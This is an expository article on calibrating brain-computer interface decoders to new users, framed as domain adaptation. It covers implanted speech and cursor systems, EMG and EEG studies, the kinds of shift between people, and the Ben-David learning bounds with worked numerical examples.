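# Calibrating a Neural Decoder to a New User as Domain Adaptation, and What That Predicts for Adapting AI Systems to Individual Operators

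## Neural decoders and the calibration of a new user

A neural decoder is a model that maps recorded brain or muscle activity to the output a person intends, such as a movement, a letter or a word. It is the central part of a brain–computer interface, which records signals through electrodes and sends the decoded output to a screen, cursor or synthetic voice. Engineers build these interfaces mainly for people who have lost speech or movement to a stroke, a spinal injury or a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles.

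A neural decoder trained on earlier users usually works worse on a new user. The usual fix is to calibrate it, which means engineers adjust the pretrained decoder with a small amount of the new user's data. Adapting a large AI model to one person is a similar problem, and the machine learning theory of domain adaptation addresses how to move a model from the data it was trained on to different data.

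### What a decoder takes in and puts out

Recording brain activity in more detail requires surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) needs no operation because its electrodes sit on the scalp, but each one picks up the summed activity of thousands of aligned nerve cells, as Yu, Mu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Technical system of electroencephalography-based brain–computer interface*. Electrodes placed on the brain's surface (electrocorticography, ECoG) or inside its tissue (stereo-EEG) give a sharper signal. Microelectrode arrays are chips a few millimetres wide that give still more detail, with each contact recording from one neuron or a handful. Surface electromyography (sEMG) instead records muscles' electrical signals through the skin, so a band at the wrist can detect the muscle activity behind finger movements.

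*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decodes neural activity into sentences. The participant, a man with ALS who was 45 when he enrolled, has 256 electrodes in the part of the cortex that controls speech movements. Every 20 milliseconds, the speech decoder receives two numbers from each electrode, 512 in total: a count of voltage spikes, and the power of the signal in the frequency band where spikes occur. Every 80 milliseconds, it outputs a probability for each of 41 classes: 39 English speech sounds (phonemes), silence, and a blank that the training method requires. Language models then pick the most likely sentence from a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words, so the word accuracy of such a system depends on the language models as well as the decoder. Two other decoders turn the man's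 imagined hand movements into cursor motion and clicks.

### Setting up one new user

*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who received his arrays in July 2023 and had his first session 25 days later. In 30 minutes he attempted 213 sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, seeing each one on a screen and waiting for a cue before trying to say it. The researchers then fitted the decoder and switched it on. The word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words intended) was 0.44%. In the second session they added 260 sentences, or 1.4 hours of data, and expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words. The error rate rose to 9.8%, then fell to 2.5% by the fifteenth session.

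The researchers could label the training data by pairing each sentence shown on the screen with the neural activity that followed. Nobody had to transcribe the man's speech, which strangers could not understand and even expert listeners followed only slowly.

Cursor decoders get their labels in much the same way. In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (2025), the computer first moved the cursor out to targets and back while the participant watched, and the researchers fitted a decoder of cursor velocity to that recording. This phase is open loop, because the user gets no feedback from the decoder. In the closed-loop phase that followed, the participant steered the cursor at low gain, sometimes with help from the computer, and could see the decoder's output and react to it. This practice supplied more training data. *MyoGestic*, a system for people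 with neural lesions, pairs a 32-channel muscle-sensing bracelet with an on-screen hand whose movements the user tries to copy.

All of these labels depend on the user having attempted what the screen showed, which nobody can check directly. If the user's attention lapses, a wrong label enters an already small dataset. Inner speech is even harder to label because, as *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) points out, researchers also have to separate the experimental cue from the content that the person generates internally.

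The man's decoder learned from his own recordings. If a decoder has already been trained on other people's data, the new user goes through the same kind of prompted trials, but ideally far fewer of them, and training continues from the existing parameters. This is called fine-tuning, and it need not change the whole model. The review *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) suggests adapting selected parts, such as the layer that takes in the electrode signals or the one that produces the final output.

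In *Multi-Subject Pretraining Enables Short-Calibration Personalization for Closed-Corpus Surface EMG Speech Decoding* (2026), researchers pretrained a speech decoder on muscle recordings and then calibrated it separately for each of 27 people not included in the pretraining. One minute of a person's data brought most of the improvement, with 25.4% of characters still wrong. After three minutes, error rates did not differ significantly from those after the full calibration set. This does not show that three minutes are as good as the full set, since a test on 27 people can miss a modest difference. The decoder also worked with a closed corpus of sentences, which is easier to decode than free speech.

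In a well-designed system, calibration continues during use. The man with ALS rates each decoded sentence at home, and each one he confirms as correct becomes a labelled example without any prompt. Software fine-tunes the decoder in the background as he talks. It trains on about two thirds of the new sentences, tests on the rest, and keeps an update only if performance on the test sentences improves.

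### What a minute of calibration costs

Card and colleagues cite two earlier implanted speech systems that needed far more training data, 17.7 hours over 13 days and 16.8 hours over 15 days, and still got about a quarter of the words wrong.

Before the implant, the man communicated at 6.8 words a minute through expert interpreters and typed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse. At home with the decoder, he averages 56. Reading prompts to recalibrate it takes time he could spend saying his own words. One recalibration in the first months took twenty sentences and about 7.5 minutes, long enough to say roughly 420 words at his later speed. He now chooses how many prompted sentences to read at the start of each day, from none to twenty.

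Cursor control also requires calibration. The participant spent an average of 16.9 minutes a day calibrating a linear decoder. Card and colleagues cut that to 9.2 minutes with a recurrent neural network, which gave him control after only 0.8 minutes. His care partners spend about 20 more minutes each day connecting the hardware and starting the system.

Calibration time in minutes understates the burden for someone who tires easily. The cursor participant rested for several minutes between runs of two to five minutes, so ten minutes of data could easily take twenty to collect. Fatigue also affected how accurately the speech system decoded what the man with ALS was trying to say, although the researchers did not measure fatigue systematically. He eventually switched from voicing his attempts to mouthing the words silently because it took less effort. These findings support Khajehnejad, Habibollahi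 and colleagues (2026), who argue in *From Neurons to Conversation* that researchers should judge speech interfaces on calibration burden as well as on accuracy with recorded data.

Several recent projects have reduced the amount of calibration data a new user must provide. In *LibriBrain100* (2026), which uses magnetoencephalography (sensors outside the head that pick up the brain's magnetic fields), the researchers worry that even 40 minutes of recording may be too much for patients. They cut the data from each new person to about 10 minutes and lost little accuracy, though all their volunteers were healthy. Duke School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* describes a speech decoder that works with as little as five minutes of a new patient's recordings, supplemented by aligned data from other patients. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring rapid natural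 bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, decode attempted finger movements on a keyboard, and according to R&D World their two participants calibrated with as few as 30 sentences. These numbers can't be used to rank the methods, because the signals, the vocabularies and the standards for calling a decoder "working" all differ.

### A person as a probability distribution

In this literature, a subject is one person who is recorded, and a session is one sitting, usually on one day. The dataset in *Electromyographic typing gesture classification dataset for neurotechnological human-machine interfaces* contains muscle recordings of 19 people typing in two sessions on different days. Even simple models did fairly well within a session, but they did much worse on another day or another person.

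*Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of deep-learning methods, treats each person i as a domain, defined as a joint probability distribution P_i(x, y) over stretches of recorded signal x and correct outputs y. It gives the probability that person i produces signal x while intending y. The distributions differ between people (P_i ≠ P_j) in the signals that occur, in what a given signal means, or in both.

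The people whose data trained the decoder are the source domains, P_1 to P_N. The new user is the target domain, P_T. Write ε_i(f) for the error of a decoder f on person i, the probability that f(x) ≠ y when the pair (x, y) comes from P_i. Training can push down the errors on the sources, ε_1(f) to ε_N(f), because the data are there. The new user cares only about ε_T(f). What engineers can do about it depends on what they have from the new person:

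1. They have nothing. Training on several domains so as to do well on an unseen one is domain generalisation, and using the result on a new person without any of that person's data is zero-shot use. The user can start at once.
2. They have signals but no labels, that is, some x from P_T without the matching y. This is unsupervised domain adaptation. The user has to wear the device for a while, at rest or at work, but need not follow prompts.
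3. They have some labelled pairs (x, y) from P_T. This is supervised domain adaptation, and few-shot adaptation if the examples are few. Prompted calibration falls here.

Strictly, the same person on another day is another domain too, which is why the man with ALS still recalibrates after nearly two years.

The EEG literature mostly covers the first two settings. Of the 37 methods Li and colleagues tabulate, only three use labelled data from the new person. The implanted speech and cursor systems described above rely on the third setting. Applying results from one literature to the other therefore requires attention to who supplied the labels.

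Tang, Spalding and Cogan (2026), in *Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Neural Interfaces*, pretrained a model on 27.9 hours of unlabelled recordings from electrodes in seven people's brains, then fitted a simple classifier on top of it. With about 164 labelled trials, the classifier matched what took 3,500 trials without pretraining. In their cross-subject test, all the labelled trials came from one "anchor" person and the others supplied none, so the saving was in source labels, not in trials from each new user. Using all the labels, the average score across 15 yes-or-no tasks was 0.587 without pretraining and 0.608 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both scores are well short of what a usable device would need.

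### Testing on people the decoder has never met

A test of zero-shot use must exclude the test person from training. The standard method is leave-one-subject-out testing. With N people, researchers train N decoders, where decoder f_−i learns from everyone except person i, and report the average of ε_i(f_−i) over all N. With larger datasets, they may instead hold out groups of people or fix one set of test subjects in advance. To test few-shot calibration, they give the decoder a few labelled trials from the held-out person and score it on that person's remaining trials.

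Many studies have used an easier test. They cut everyone's recordings into short windows and split the windows at random, so pieces of the same person's recording land in both the training and test sets. This data leakage badly distorts results in EEG because the signal identifies a person almost like a fingerprint. In one experiment that Li and colleagues cite, a standard network identified which of 40 people a recording came from 62.6% of the time, against 2.5% by chance.

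When the task is to diagnose a disease, each person's recordings all have the same label, ill or healthy. A model that recognises people from its training data can therefore score near-perfectly while having learned little about the disease. Li and colleagues describe accuracy falling from above 95% to about 60% when such models are tested on new people. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* examined 63 papers, of which only 17 clearly kept test subjects out of training.

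Accuracy can be high even when no subject appears in both the training and test sets. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features* used such a split and reported a mean balanced accuracy of 93.5%.

The worst problem with random splits doesn't affect speech and movement decoders, because every user produces every label and knowing who is speaking doesn't reveal what they are saying. But a random split still overstates how well a decoder will work on a new user, because it tests the decoder on people whose labelled data it already has, often in quantity. It therefore hides the drop in performance that calibration is meant to correct.

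Is calibrating a neural decoder to a new user a case of domain adaptation? If so, the theory's predictions about small amounts of target data should hold for it. What would that imply for AI systems fitted to one person?

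## What differs from one person to the next

The predictions of domain adaptation theory depend on how the source and target domains differ. Each person's distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), where P(x) is how often the signal x occurs and P(y | x) is how likely the person is to intend y when it does. Two people can differ in either factor, or in what the numbers in x refer to. For example, the same electrode in the array can sit next to different neurons in each person.

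### Four kinds of difference

Under covariate shift, P(x) differs between people but P(y | x) stays the same. The new user produces signals that were rare among earlier users, but each signal still calls for the same output. Differences in movement style can cause this. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes tests of a Meta wristband that decodes muscle signals, on people who had never used such a decoder for the task. Some of them swiped their thumbs too slowly, and many wrote one slow, deliberate letter at a time, which did not always trigger the decoder. A slow swipe still calls for the same output as a fast one, but the decoder had probably seen few slow swipes in training. The researchers coached 20–25% of participants on the wrist and gesture tasks, and about 80% on handwriting, to use styles that suited the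 decoder.

Conditional shift means that P(y | x) differs between people, so the same signal calls for different outputs in different people. Sensor placement can cause it. If a wristband sits one electrode further round the arm, the pattern that used to accompany an index-finger pinch may now accompany a middle-finger pinch. Differences in mental strategy can also cause it. When asked to imagine moving a hand, one person may picture the movement while another recalls how it feels. Li and colleagues list cognitive strategy among the sources of variation in EEG, and note that the signs of a seizure or of happiness vary between people in scalp location, frequency and strength.

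People also differ in how often they intend each output, P(y). Suppose a signal is twice as likely during a swipe as during a pinch. For someone who swipes and pinches equally often, the signal indicates a swipe with probability 2/3. For someone who pinches four times as often as they swipe, that probability is 1/3, because P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) P(y). The best guess changes even though both people make the gestures in the same way. Engineers can correct for this by reweighting the decoder's probabilities if they know the new frequencies. The problem is mostly absent from laboratory data, where the prompts fix P(y) for everyone, and appears when people go home and choose their own words and gestures.

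The last difference is that the inputs themselves don't match. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2025) describes NDT3, a decoder pretrained on up to 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans with implanted electrodes. Electrode 17 records different neurons in each of them, so their input vectors can have the same length while the entries don't correspond. With EEG the entries roughly correspond, since laboratories place electrodes at standard positions, but the number of electrodes varies. *Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders* (Lopes, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) uses four datasets, one with 13 electrodes and another with 128, and cuts two of the four down to the same 21 positions.

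These categories depend on how engineers define the input. Suppose a muscle signal measures 10 microvolts for a pinch and 4 at rest in person A, and 5 and 2 in person B, who has more fat between muscle and skin. A reading of 4.5 then suggests rest in A and a pinch in B, which is conditional shift. Dividing each reading by that person's average removes the difference without needing labels. But this works only if A and B pinch equally often, because resting more also lowers a person's average.

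### Two neurons and seven trials

Ye and colleagues give a small example of a difference that other people's data cannot resolve. An implant records two noisy neurons, one that fires when the user moves left and one that fires when the user moves right. In a new user, electrode 1 may have landed beside the "left" neuron and electrode 2 beside the "right" one (the straight arrangement), or the other way round (the swapped arrangement).

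If the user moves left on half of the trials, the distribution of unlabelled signals is

P(x) = ½ P(x | left) + ½ P(x | right).

Switching from straight to swapped exchanges the two terms but doesn't change their sum. This is conditional shift without covariate shift, because the correct output for every signal would be reversed but even a million unlabelled trials would look the same either way.

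Labelled trials settle the question quickly. Suppose that on each trial the neuron that should fire more does so with probability 0.8. One labelled trial then identifies the right arrangement 80% of the time. A majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three trials, 94.2% with five and 96.7% with seven, so about seven trials are enough for 95% confidence. If the neurons are noisier and the one that should fire more does so on only 60% of trials, it takes about 65 trials.

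Other people's data can show how strongly such neurons fire, how noisy they are, and that only two arrangements exist. That reduces calibration to a single yes-or-no question. But the data can't bring the number below seven, because which neuron ends up beside which electrode depends on chance in the new user's surgery. This reasoning depends on both arrangements being equally common. If 95% of earlier users had the straight arrangement, engineers could assume the same of a new user and be right 95% of the time without any labels.

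The number of trials needed grows slowly with the number of neurons, because each trial provides information about all of them. If 100 neurons each had an unknown preferred direction and independent noise, about 25 labelled trials would be enough to identify all 100 directions correctly with 95% confidence.

Unlabelled trials can distinguish a straight user from a swapped one if the user moves in one direction more often and the engineers know the proportion. If the user moves left on 70% of trials, neuron 1 fires more on 62% of trials in a straight user and 38% in a swapped one, and about 45 unlabelled trials can tell these apart. If the engineers don't know the proportion, they can't tell which user they have, because 62% fits both a straight user who mostly moves left and a swapped user who mostly moves right.

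### Recognising people from their signals

Many attempts to measure differences between people test how easily a computer can tell them apart. One network, for example, picked the right person out of 40 from EEG 62.6% of the time. *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (2026) reports that EEGNet, a small standard network, identified people 94.4% of the time on one dataset of imagined movements and 79.1% of the time on another.

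The same paper compares identity and task on one scale, the distance of a group of trials' average signal power from a reference, relative to the spread within the group. A transformation designed to suppress identity left 13.8% of the deviation between people and 55.8% of the deviation between imagined movements on the first dataset, and 20.9% and 44.3% on the second. So a good part of what distinguishes people is separate from what distinguishes their intentions, although the transformation also removed about half of the task signal. After the transformation, EEGNet could still identify people 83.3% of the time on the first dataset and 38.1% on the second, far above chance.

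In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) examined three large networks pretrained on unlabelled EEG. They split the variance in each network's internal representation into a share due to the person, a share due to the label (such as resting or doing mental arithmetic) and a remainder. In all 12 pairings of a network with a dataset, the person's share was 13 to 89 times what random numbers would give. Fine-tuning on the task raised the person's share in all 12.

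Lin and colleagues also traced part of this signature to the smooth background of EEG, whose power falls as frequency rises. This background differs stably between people and reflects both the balance of excitation and inhibition in the cortex and properties of the electrodes. Removing it made people harder to identify in two of the three networks, by 9 to 19 percentage points, but not in the third. The review *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) adds skull thickness and cortical folding as anatomical causes of differences between people.

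Liu and Beyette (2026), in *Overcoming subject variability in P300 decoding based on quantification by deep learning*, turn identifiability into a definition. The P300 is a brain response about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus the person is watching for. For N people they define subject variability as the average distance between any two people's distributions of data:

D_avg = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} d(P_i, P_j).

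Distances between high-dimensional distributions are hard to compute, so they train a network to identify the person and use its confidence as a stand-in.

None of these identification measures uses the intended outputs, which limits what they can show. Two users with swapped neurons have identical signal distributions, so D_avg would be zero and identification would be at chance, yet a decoder that was right 80% of the time for one would be wrong 80% of the time for the other. Conversely, if one person's recordings all carried a constant offset, a network could identify that person perfectly, but subtracting the offset would fix the decoder.

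In Liu and Beyette's results, the network's representations separated people clearly, yet a single decoder worked almost as well as personal ones. A decoder with 161 parameters, trained on the pooled data of 22 people, scored 0.848, while separate decoders for each person scored 0.874, with chance again at 0.5. This shows that one function can serve all of these people fairly well, which could not happen if conditional shift between them were large. It was not a zero-shot test, because the pooled decoder had trained on data from all 22.

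Lin and colleagues made two measurements that come closer to separating the kinds of shift. In the first, they erased the directions in the representation that identify the person. This improved decoding of the label by 6 to 12 percentage points where each person had supplied recordings under both labels. Part of the difference between people therefore carried no information about the task and interfered with decoding, as expected under covariate shift.

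Their other measurement is a test for conditional shift. For each person s they take the difference between the average representation under one label and under the other:

Δ_s = f̄_{s,1} − f̄_{s,0}.

They then average the cosine similarity of Δ_s over all pairs of people. A value near 1 means people express the contrast in the same direction, and a value near 0 means each person has their own direction. A straight user paired with a swapped user would score −1, and a population split evenly between the two would also average about 0. The test needs labelled data from everyone, and each person must produce both labels, so it suits movement or speech better than diagnosis. Lin and colleagues recommend running it before making any claim about calibration.

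### Some people are harder to decode

People also differ in how consistent their signals are. Velut, Thielen and colleagues (2026), in *Neurophysiological screening of individual variability for robust decoding in c-VEP-based BCI*, analysed EEG from 24 people looking at flashing targets. The best predictor of decoding accuracy was how similar a person's responses to individual flashes were to one another (correlation of about 0.80). People decoded with over 90% accuracy also had larger responses and more power in certain frequency bands than those below 70%. A 22-second recording was enough for this screening.

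*Quantifying Event-Related (De)Synchronization Variability for Brain-Computer Interface* (2026) collects similar measures for imagined movement, including how much the usual drop in brain-rhythm power varies across a person's trials of the same class. These measures use labels, but they describe noise within a person, and their group averages don't show whether two people's signals mean the same thing. If a person's signals are inconsistent, even a decoder fitted to unlimited data of their own would make many errors, which limits the benefit of better transfer from other people.

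### One person's decoder on another person

The most direct way to measure differences between people is to train a decoder on one person and test it on another. Kaifosh and Reardon did this for 100 people who had each recorded at least five sessions of nine hand gestures, taking the wristband off and repositioning it between sessions. They held out one session per person, trained on two, three or four of the others, and scored each decoder by the share of prompted gestures it failed to detect correctly.

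Each person's decoder improved substantially with more sessions. The same decoders did much worse on other people, and extra sessions helped only a little. For 98 of the 100 participants, their own decoder outperformed the other 99.

The researchers also checked whether people fall into a few types, in which case engineers could train one decoder per type and pick the right one for a new user. A two-dimensional map of how well each decoder transferred to each person showed no obvious clusters, although such a map could miss subtle ones. No one's decoder worked well for everyone, either. How well a person's decoder worked on others was nearly unrelated to how well others' decoders worked on that person (r = 0.11, p = 0.26).

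The raw signals suggest why transfer is hard. Repetitions of a gesture resembled one another within a single placement of the band, but across sessions and people, two examples of the same gesture were often as far apart as examples of two different gestures. This comparison uses labels, but it doesn't establish the kind of shift, because two people's pinches can be very different without either resembling anyone's swipe.

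Kaifosh and Reardon also found that a single decoder trained on thousands of people classified new people's gestures with over 90% accuracy and no calibration. A fixed decoder could not do this if the same wrist signal regularly meant different gestures in different people. So for this device, most of the gap is probably covariate shift. The one-person decoders failed because they met signals unlike any in their training data, while the pooled decoder had trained on similar signals from someone. The gesture also accounted for a larger share of the variance with each layer of the pooled network.

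For implanted electrodes, the evidence points to mismatched inputs. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned NDT3 with one minute of data from a test session in which a monkey reached for targets, plus data from other sessions. Sessions from the same monkey helped a lot, even after large-scale pretraining, while data from a different monkey doing the same task helped only models that had no pretraining.

The researchers then kept the extra data from the same monkey but shuffled the order of the electrode channels in the test session. The neurons and behaviour were unchanged, but the channels no longer lined up with those in the extra data. This reduced the benefit to the level of data from a different monkey. NDT3 reads channels in blocks of 32, and shifting every channel by half a block reduced the benefit just as much. Shuffling whole blocks, with the channels inside each block kept together, reduced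 it less.

So an input mismatch is enough to explain the poor transfer between these animals, though it may not be the only cause. Ye and colleagues caution that some of the sensitivity may come from how NDT3 groups its channels, in which case another design might be less sensitive.

### People compared with days

Both experiments found a larger shift between people than between sessions of one person, but the reasons differ with the sensor. An implant stays roughly in place, so it may record many of the same neurons the next day. A wristband moves each time the user puts it on, so its placement already varies between one person's sessions, and a new person adds differences in anatomy and behaviour.

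Lopes and colleagues show the same pattern for EEG by plotting each trial's covariance, which summarizes how the electrodes' signals vary together. Trials from one person's two sessions overlap heavily, while trials from two different people form separate clusters. The plot is an illustration with very few people, and it concerns only P(x).

The shift between sessions can still affect decoding. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) examines ten EEG sessions in which one participant silently spoke words. Trials from the same session resembled each other more than they resembled trials from other sessions, and the first session was far from most of the rest. A decoder trained on the other nine might do poorly on the first. These distances again don't account for which word the participant intended, so they can't show whether the same signal came to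 mean a different word.

One way to estimate the covariate part of the gap is to correct each person's signals without labels and measure how much accuracy recovers. Velut and colleagues aligned each person's data to a common reference, and with one network architecture they reached 93% accuracy both within and across people, while their other decoders lost 15–20% when moved to a new person. Some of that accuracy may come from labels, because their pipeline also includes a spatial filter fitted to labelled flashes from the new person's calibration, so the result doesn't show that the loss was all covariate shift.

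The alignment that Lopes and colleagues tested is cleaner in this respect, because it rescales each person's recordings by their own average covariance and uses no labels. Across 44 people and three networks, it raised accuracy by a median of 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points, so it removed at least that much of the gap without information about what anyone intended. The rest could be conditional shift or covariate shift that rescaling doesn't correct, and telling them apart requires labelled trials from the new user.

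## What domain adaptation theory says about a few labelled examples

Calibrating a decoder to a new user fits the standard definition of domain adaptation. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) counts personalised systems as a case of it, with one individual as the target and a set of individuals as the source. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on many people's email and a new user who has marked only a few messages. With neural signals in place of emails, this is few-shot calibration. Most later theory builds on the 2010 paper's theorems or tries to repair them.

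### A ceiling on the new user's error

The main theorem concerns yes-or-no outputs, such as left or right. Let H be the class of decoders that engineers are willing to consider, for example every linear decoder, or every setting of one network's weights. Pool the earlier users into one source domain S and let T be the new user. Then every decoder h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ,

where ε_S(h) is its error on the earlier users and ε_T(h) its error on the new one.

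The divergence d_HΔH measures how differently the two groups' signals are distributed, as far as decoders in H can detect. Take two decoders h and h′ and count how often they disagree on the earlier users' signals, then on the new user's. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair can produce:

d_HΔH = 2 × max over h, h′ of |Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|.

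It ranges from 0 to 2 and involves no labels.

The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single decoder in the class can reach:

λ = min over h of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)].

The proof uses the triangle inequality to compare h with h*, the decoder that reaches λ. If h is wrong about a signal, then either h* is also wrong about it or the two disagree. So the new user's error is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the new user's signals. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most ½ d_HΔH higher than on the earlier users' signals. On the earlier users' signals, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. The new user's error is therefore at most ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ, where λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

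Engineers can measure the source error on held-out trials from earlier users. Once the new user has worn the device for a while, they can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell this person's signals from everyone else's. If it misclassifies a fraction e_S of the earlier users' signals and e_T of the new user's, the estimate is 2(1 − e_S − e_T). The networks that identify people from their EEG therefore measure something close to this term. A classifier that is wrong 10% of the time on each side gives a divergence of 1.6, which adds 0.8 to the bound. Guessing gives an error of 0.5, so a bound above that is useless. If H is flexible enough to recognise people as well as EEGNet did, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a new EEG user.

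The joint error λ is large when the same signal should produce different outputs for different people, but noise also raises it. Suppose two users are identical, and the best possible decoder is wrong on 20% of trials for each. Then λ = 0.4 and the bound is 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.6, although the decoder's true error on the new user is 0.2.

λ can't exceed any single decoder's errors on the two groups added together. The Meta wristband decoder classified new people's gestures with over 90% accuracy. If it did at least as well on the people it trained on, λ for the average new user is below 0.2. But establishing this bound takes labelled data from new users. Ben-David and colleagues likewise note that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source decoder, and they assume λ is negligible in their own experiments.

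This problem is common. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates learning bounds, about two thirds of which contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. The survey also covers the discrepancy distance, a version of the divergence that works for other measures of error. A cursor decoder would need this version because its output is a velocity.

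### How much weight the new user's labels deserve

The bound above uses no labels from the new user, so it describes zero-shot use. For calibration, Ben-David and colleagues analyse training on a mixture. With m_S labelled examples from earlier users and m_T from the new user, the engineers choose the decoder that minimises

α × (error on the new user's examples) + (1 − α) × (error on the earlier users' examples),

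where the weight α is between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the trained decoder's error exceeds that of the best decoder for this user by at most

2√(d (α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S)) + 2(1 − α)A, with A = ½ d_HΔH + λ.

Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of H, a measure of its complexity. It is the largest number of signals that decoders in H can label in every possible way. For linear decoders, d is the number of inputs plus one.

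The square root is the cost of having a finite sample, and it is smallest when every example counts equally. The other term is the cost of learning from the wrong people, and it falls to zero as α approaches 1. The best compromise depends on D² = d/A². If m_T ≥ D², the best α is 1 and the earlier users' data should be dropped. Otherwise it is

α = m_T/(m_T + m_S) × (1 + m_S/√(D²(m_S + m_T) − m_S m_T)).

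If d = 100, A = 0.2 and there are 10,000 source labels, then D² = 100/0.04 = 2,500. With 100 labels from the new user, α is 0.03. Those labels are 1% of the data and get 3% of the weight, so each one counts about three times as much as a label from an earlier user. The table shows how this changes as the new user supplies more labels.

| New user's labels | Best α | Bound at best α | Bound using earlier users only | Bound using new user only |
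|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 2,000 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With these numbers, 100 calibration labels lower the bound only from 0.60 to 0.59. In practice, a little calibration data can help much more. In the muscle-based speech study of 27 people, one minute of data brought most of the improvement.

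With an unlimited pool of earlier users, the formula behaves even more oddly. The (1 − α)²/m_S term vanishes and the bound becomes a straight line in α, so its minimum is always at α = 0 or α = 1. Minimising the bound then means ignoring the new user's labels until there are 2,500 of them, and ignoring the earlier users after that. In practice, calibration works by combining both sources of data.

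The problem is worse when d is large. The implanted speech system supplies 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds, so a linear yes-or-no decoder that reads one such set has d = 513. With A = 0.2, its D² is about 12,800 labels. The theorem also assumes independent examples, but successive time steps in a recording are not independent, so an hour of speech contains far fewer independent examples than time steps.

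Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory by classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing as the target domain. With d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, D² was about 3,130, and they say they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful values. For two of the source domains, books and DVDs, the divergence alone was well above ½. But test error fell and then rose as α increased, much as the bound did, and the α that minimised the approximate bound also gave a low test error. More target labels raised the best α, and more distant source domains gave higher error.

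For calibration, this supports giving each label from the new user more weight than each label from an earlier user, and increasing the total weight of the new user's labels as they accumulate. Engineers can tune α on held-out trials from people who have already calibrated. They shouldn't use D² to decide how many trials to ask for.

### Seven labels and a bound of 1.2

The theory fails more seriously on the two-neuron example, where the new user's electrodes may be swapped relative to earlier users'. Suppose all the earlier users had the straight arrangement and the new user has the swapped one. The unlabelled signals have the same distribution, so the divergence is zero. If a signal means left with probability p for the earlier users, it means left with probability 1 − p for the new one. A decoder that answers "left" is then wrong with probability 1 − p on the earlier users and p on the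 new one, which always adds up to 1. So λ = 1 for every class of decoders. For the straight decoder, which is wrong 20% of the time on earlier users, the bound is 0.2 + 0 + 1 = 1.2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information.

Yet seven labelled trials are enough to identify the right arrangement with over 95% confidence. The weighted bound doesn't reflect this. With A = 1 and d = 100, minimizing it means ignoring the earlier users' data once the new user has provided 100 labels, and the bound doesn't fall to 0.5 until there are 1,600.

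The reason is that the bound does not account for how few ways users can differ. It treats earlier users' data as an imperfect substitute for the new user's data, and the class of decoders that engineers chose at the start determines d. But the earlier data can also rule out most of that class. Here, that leaves only two decoders to choose between, however complicated each one is.

A standard result for a finite list of decoders, which Kouw and Loog restate, shows how much this helps. If the list has K decoders and engineers test them on n labelled trials, then with probability 1 − δ the measured and true errors differ by at most

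√((ln K + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

Estimating each error to within 0.3 is enough to tell an error of 0.2 from one of 0.8. With K = 2 and δ = 0.05, that takes 25 labelled trials, which is more than seven but far fewer than 1,600. With 1,000 candidates it takes 59, provided every wrong candidate also has an error of 0.8. The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of ways users can differ, so it depends on how short a list of candidates the earlier users can supply.

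### Matching the signals can raise the error

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, replace λ with a term that measures conditional shift directly. Let f_S(x) be the probability that signal x means "left" for the source, and f_T(x) the same for the target. Their bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d̃ + min{E_S|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, E_T|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|},

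where d̃ is a divergence similar to d_HΔH, and E_S and E_T are averages over the source's and the target's signals. For the swapped user, f_S and f_T are 0.8 and 0.2 or the reverse, so they always differ by 0.6. The bound is then 0.2 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.8, which is exactly the straight decoder's error on that user. When two users are identical but noisy, the last term is zero, so the bound no longer counts the noise three times.

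This version describes zero-shot use much better. It still needs the new user's labels to evaluate f_T, and it doesn't show how quickly a few labels would reduce the error.

Zhao and colleagues mainly criticize a popular strategy for adapting without labels. Engineers train a network to transform the signals so that source and target look alike while keeping the source error low. This reduces the first two terms of the Ben-David bound but can increase λ.

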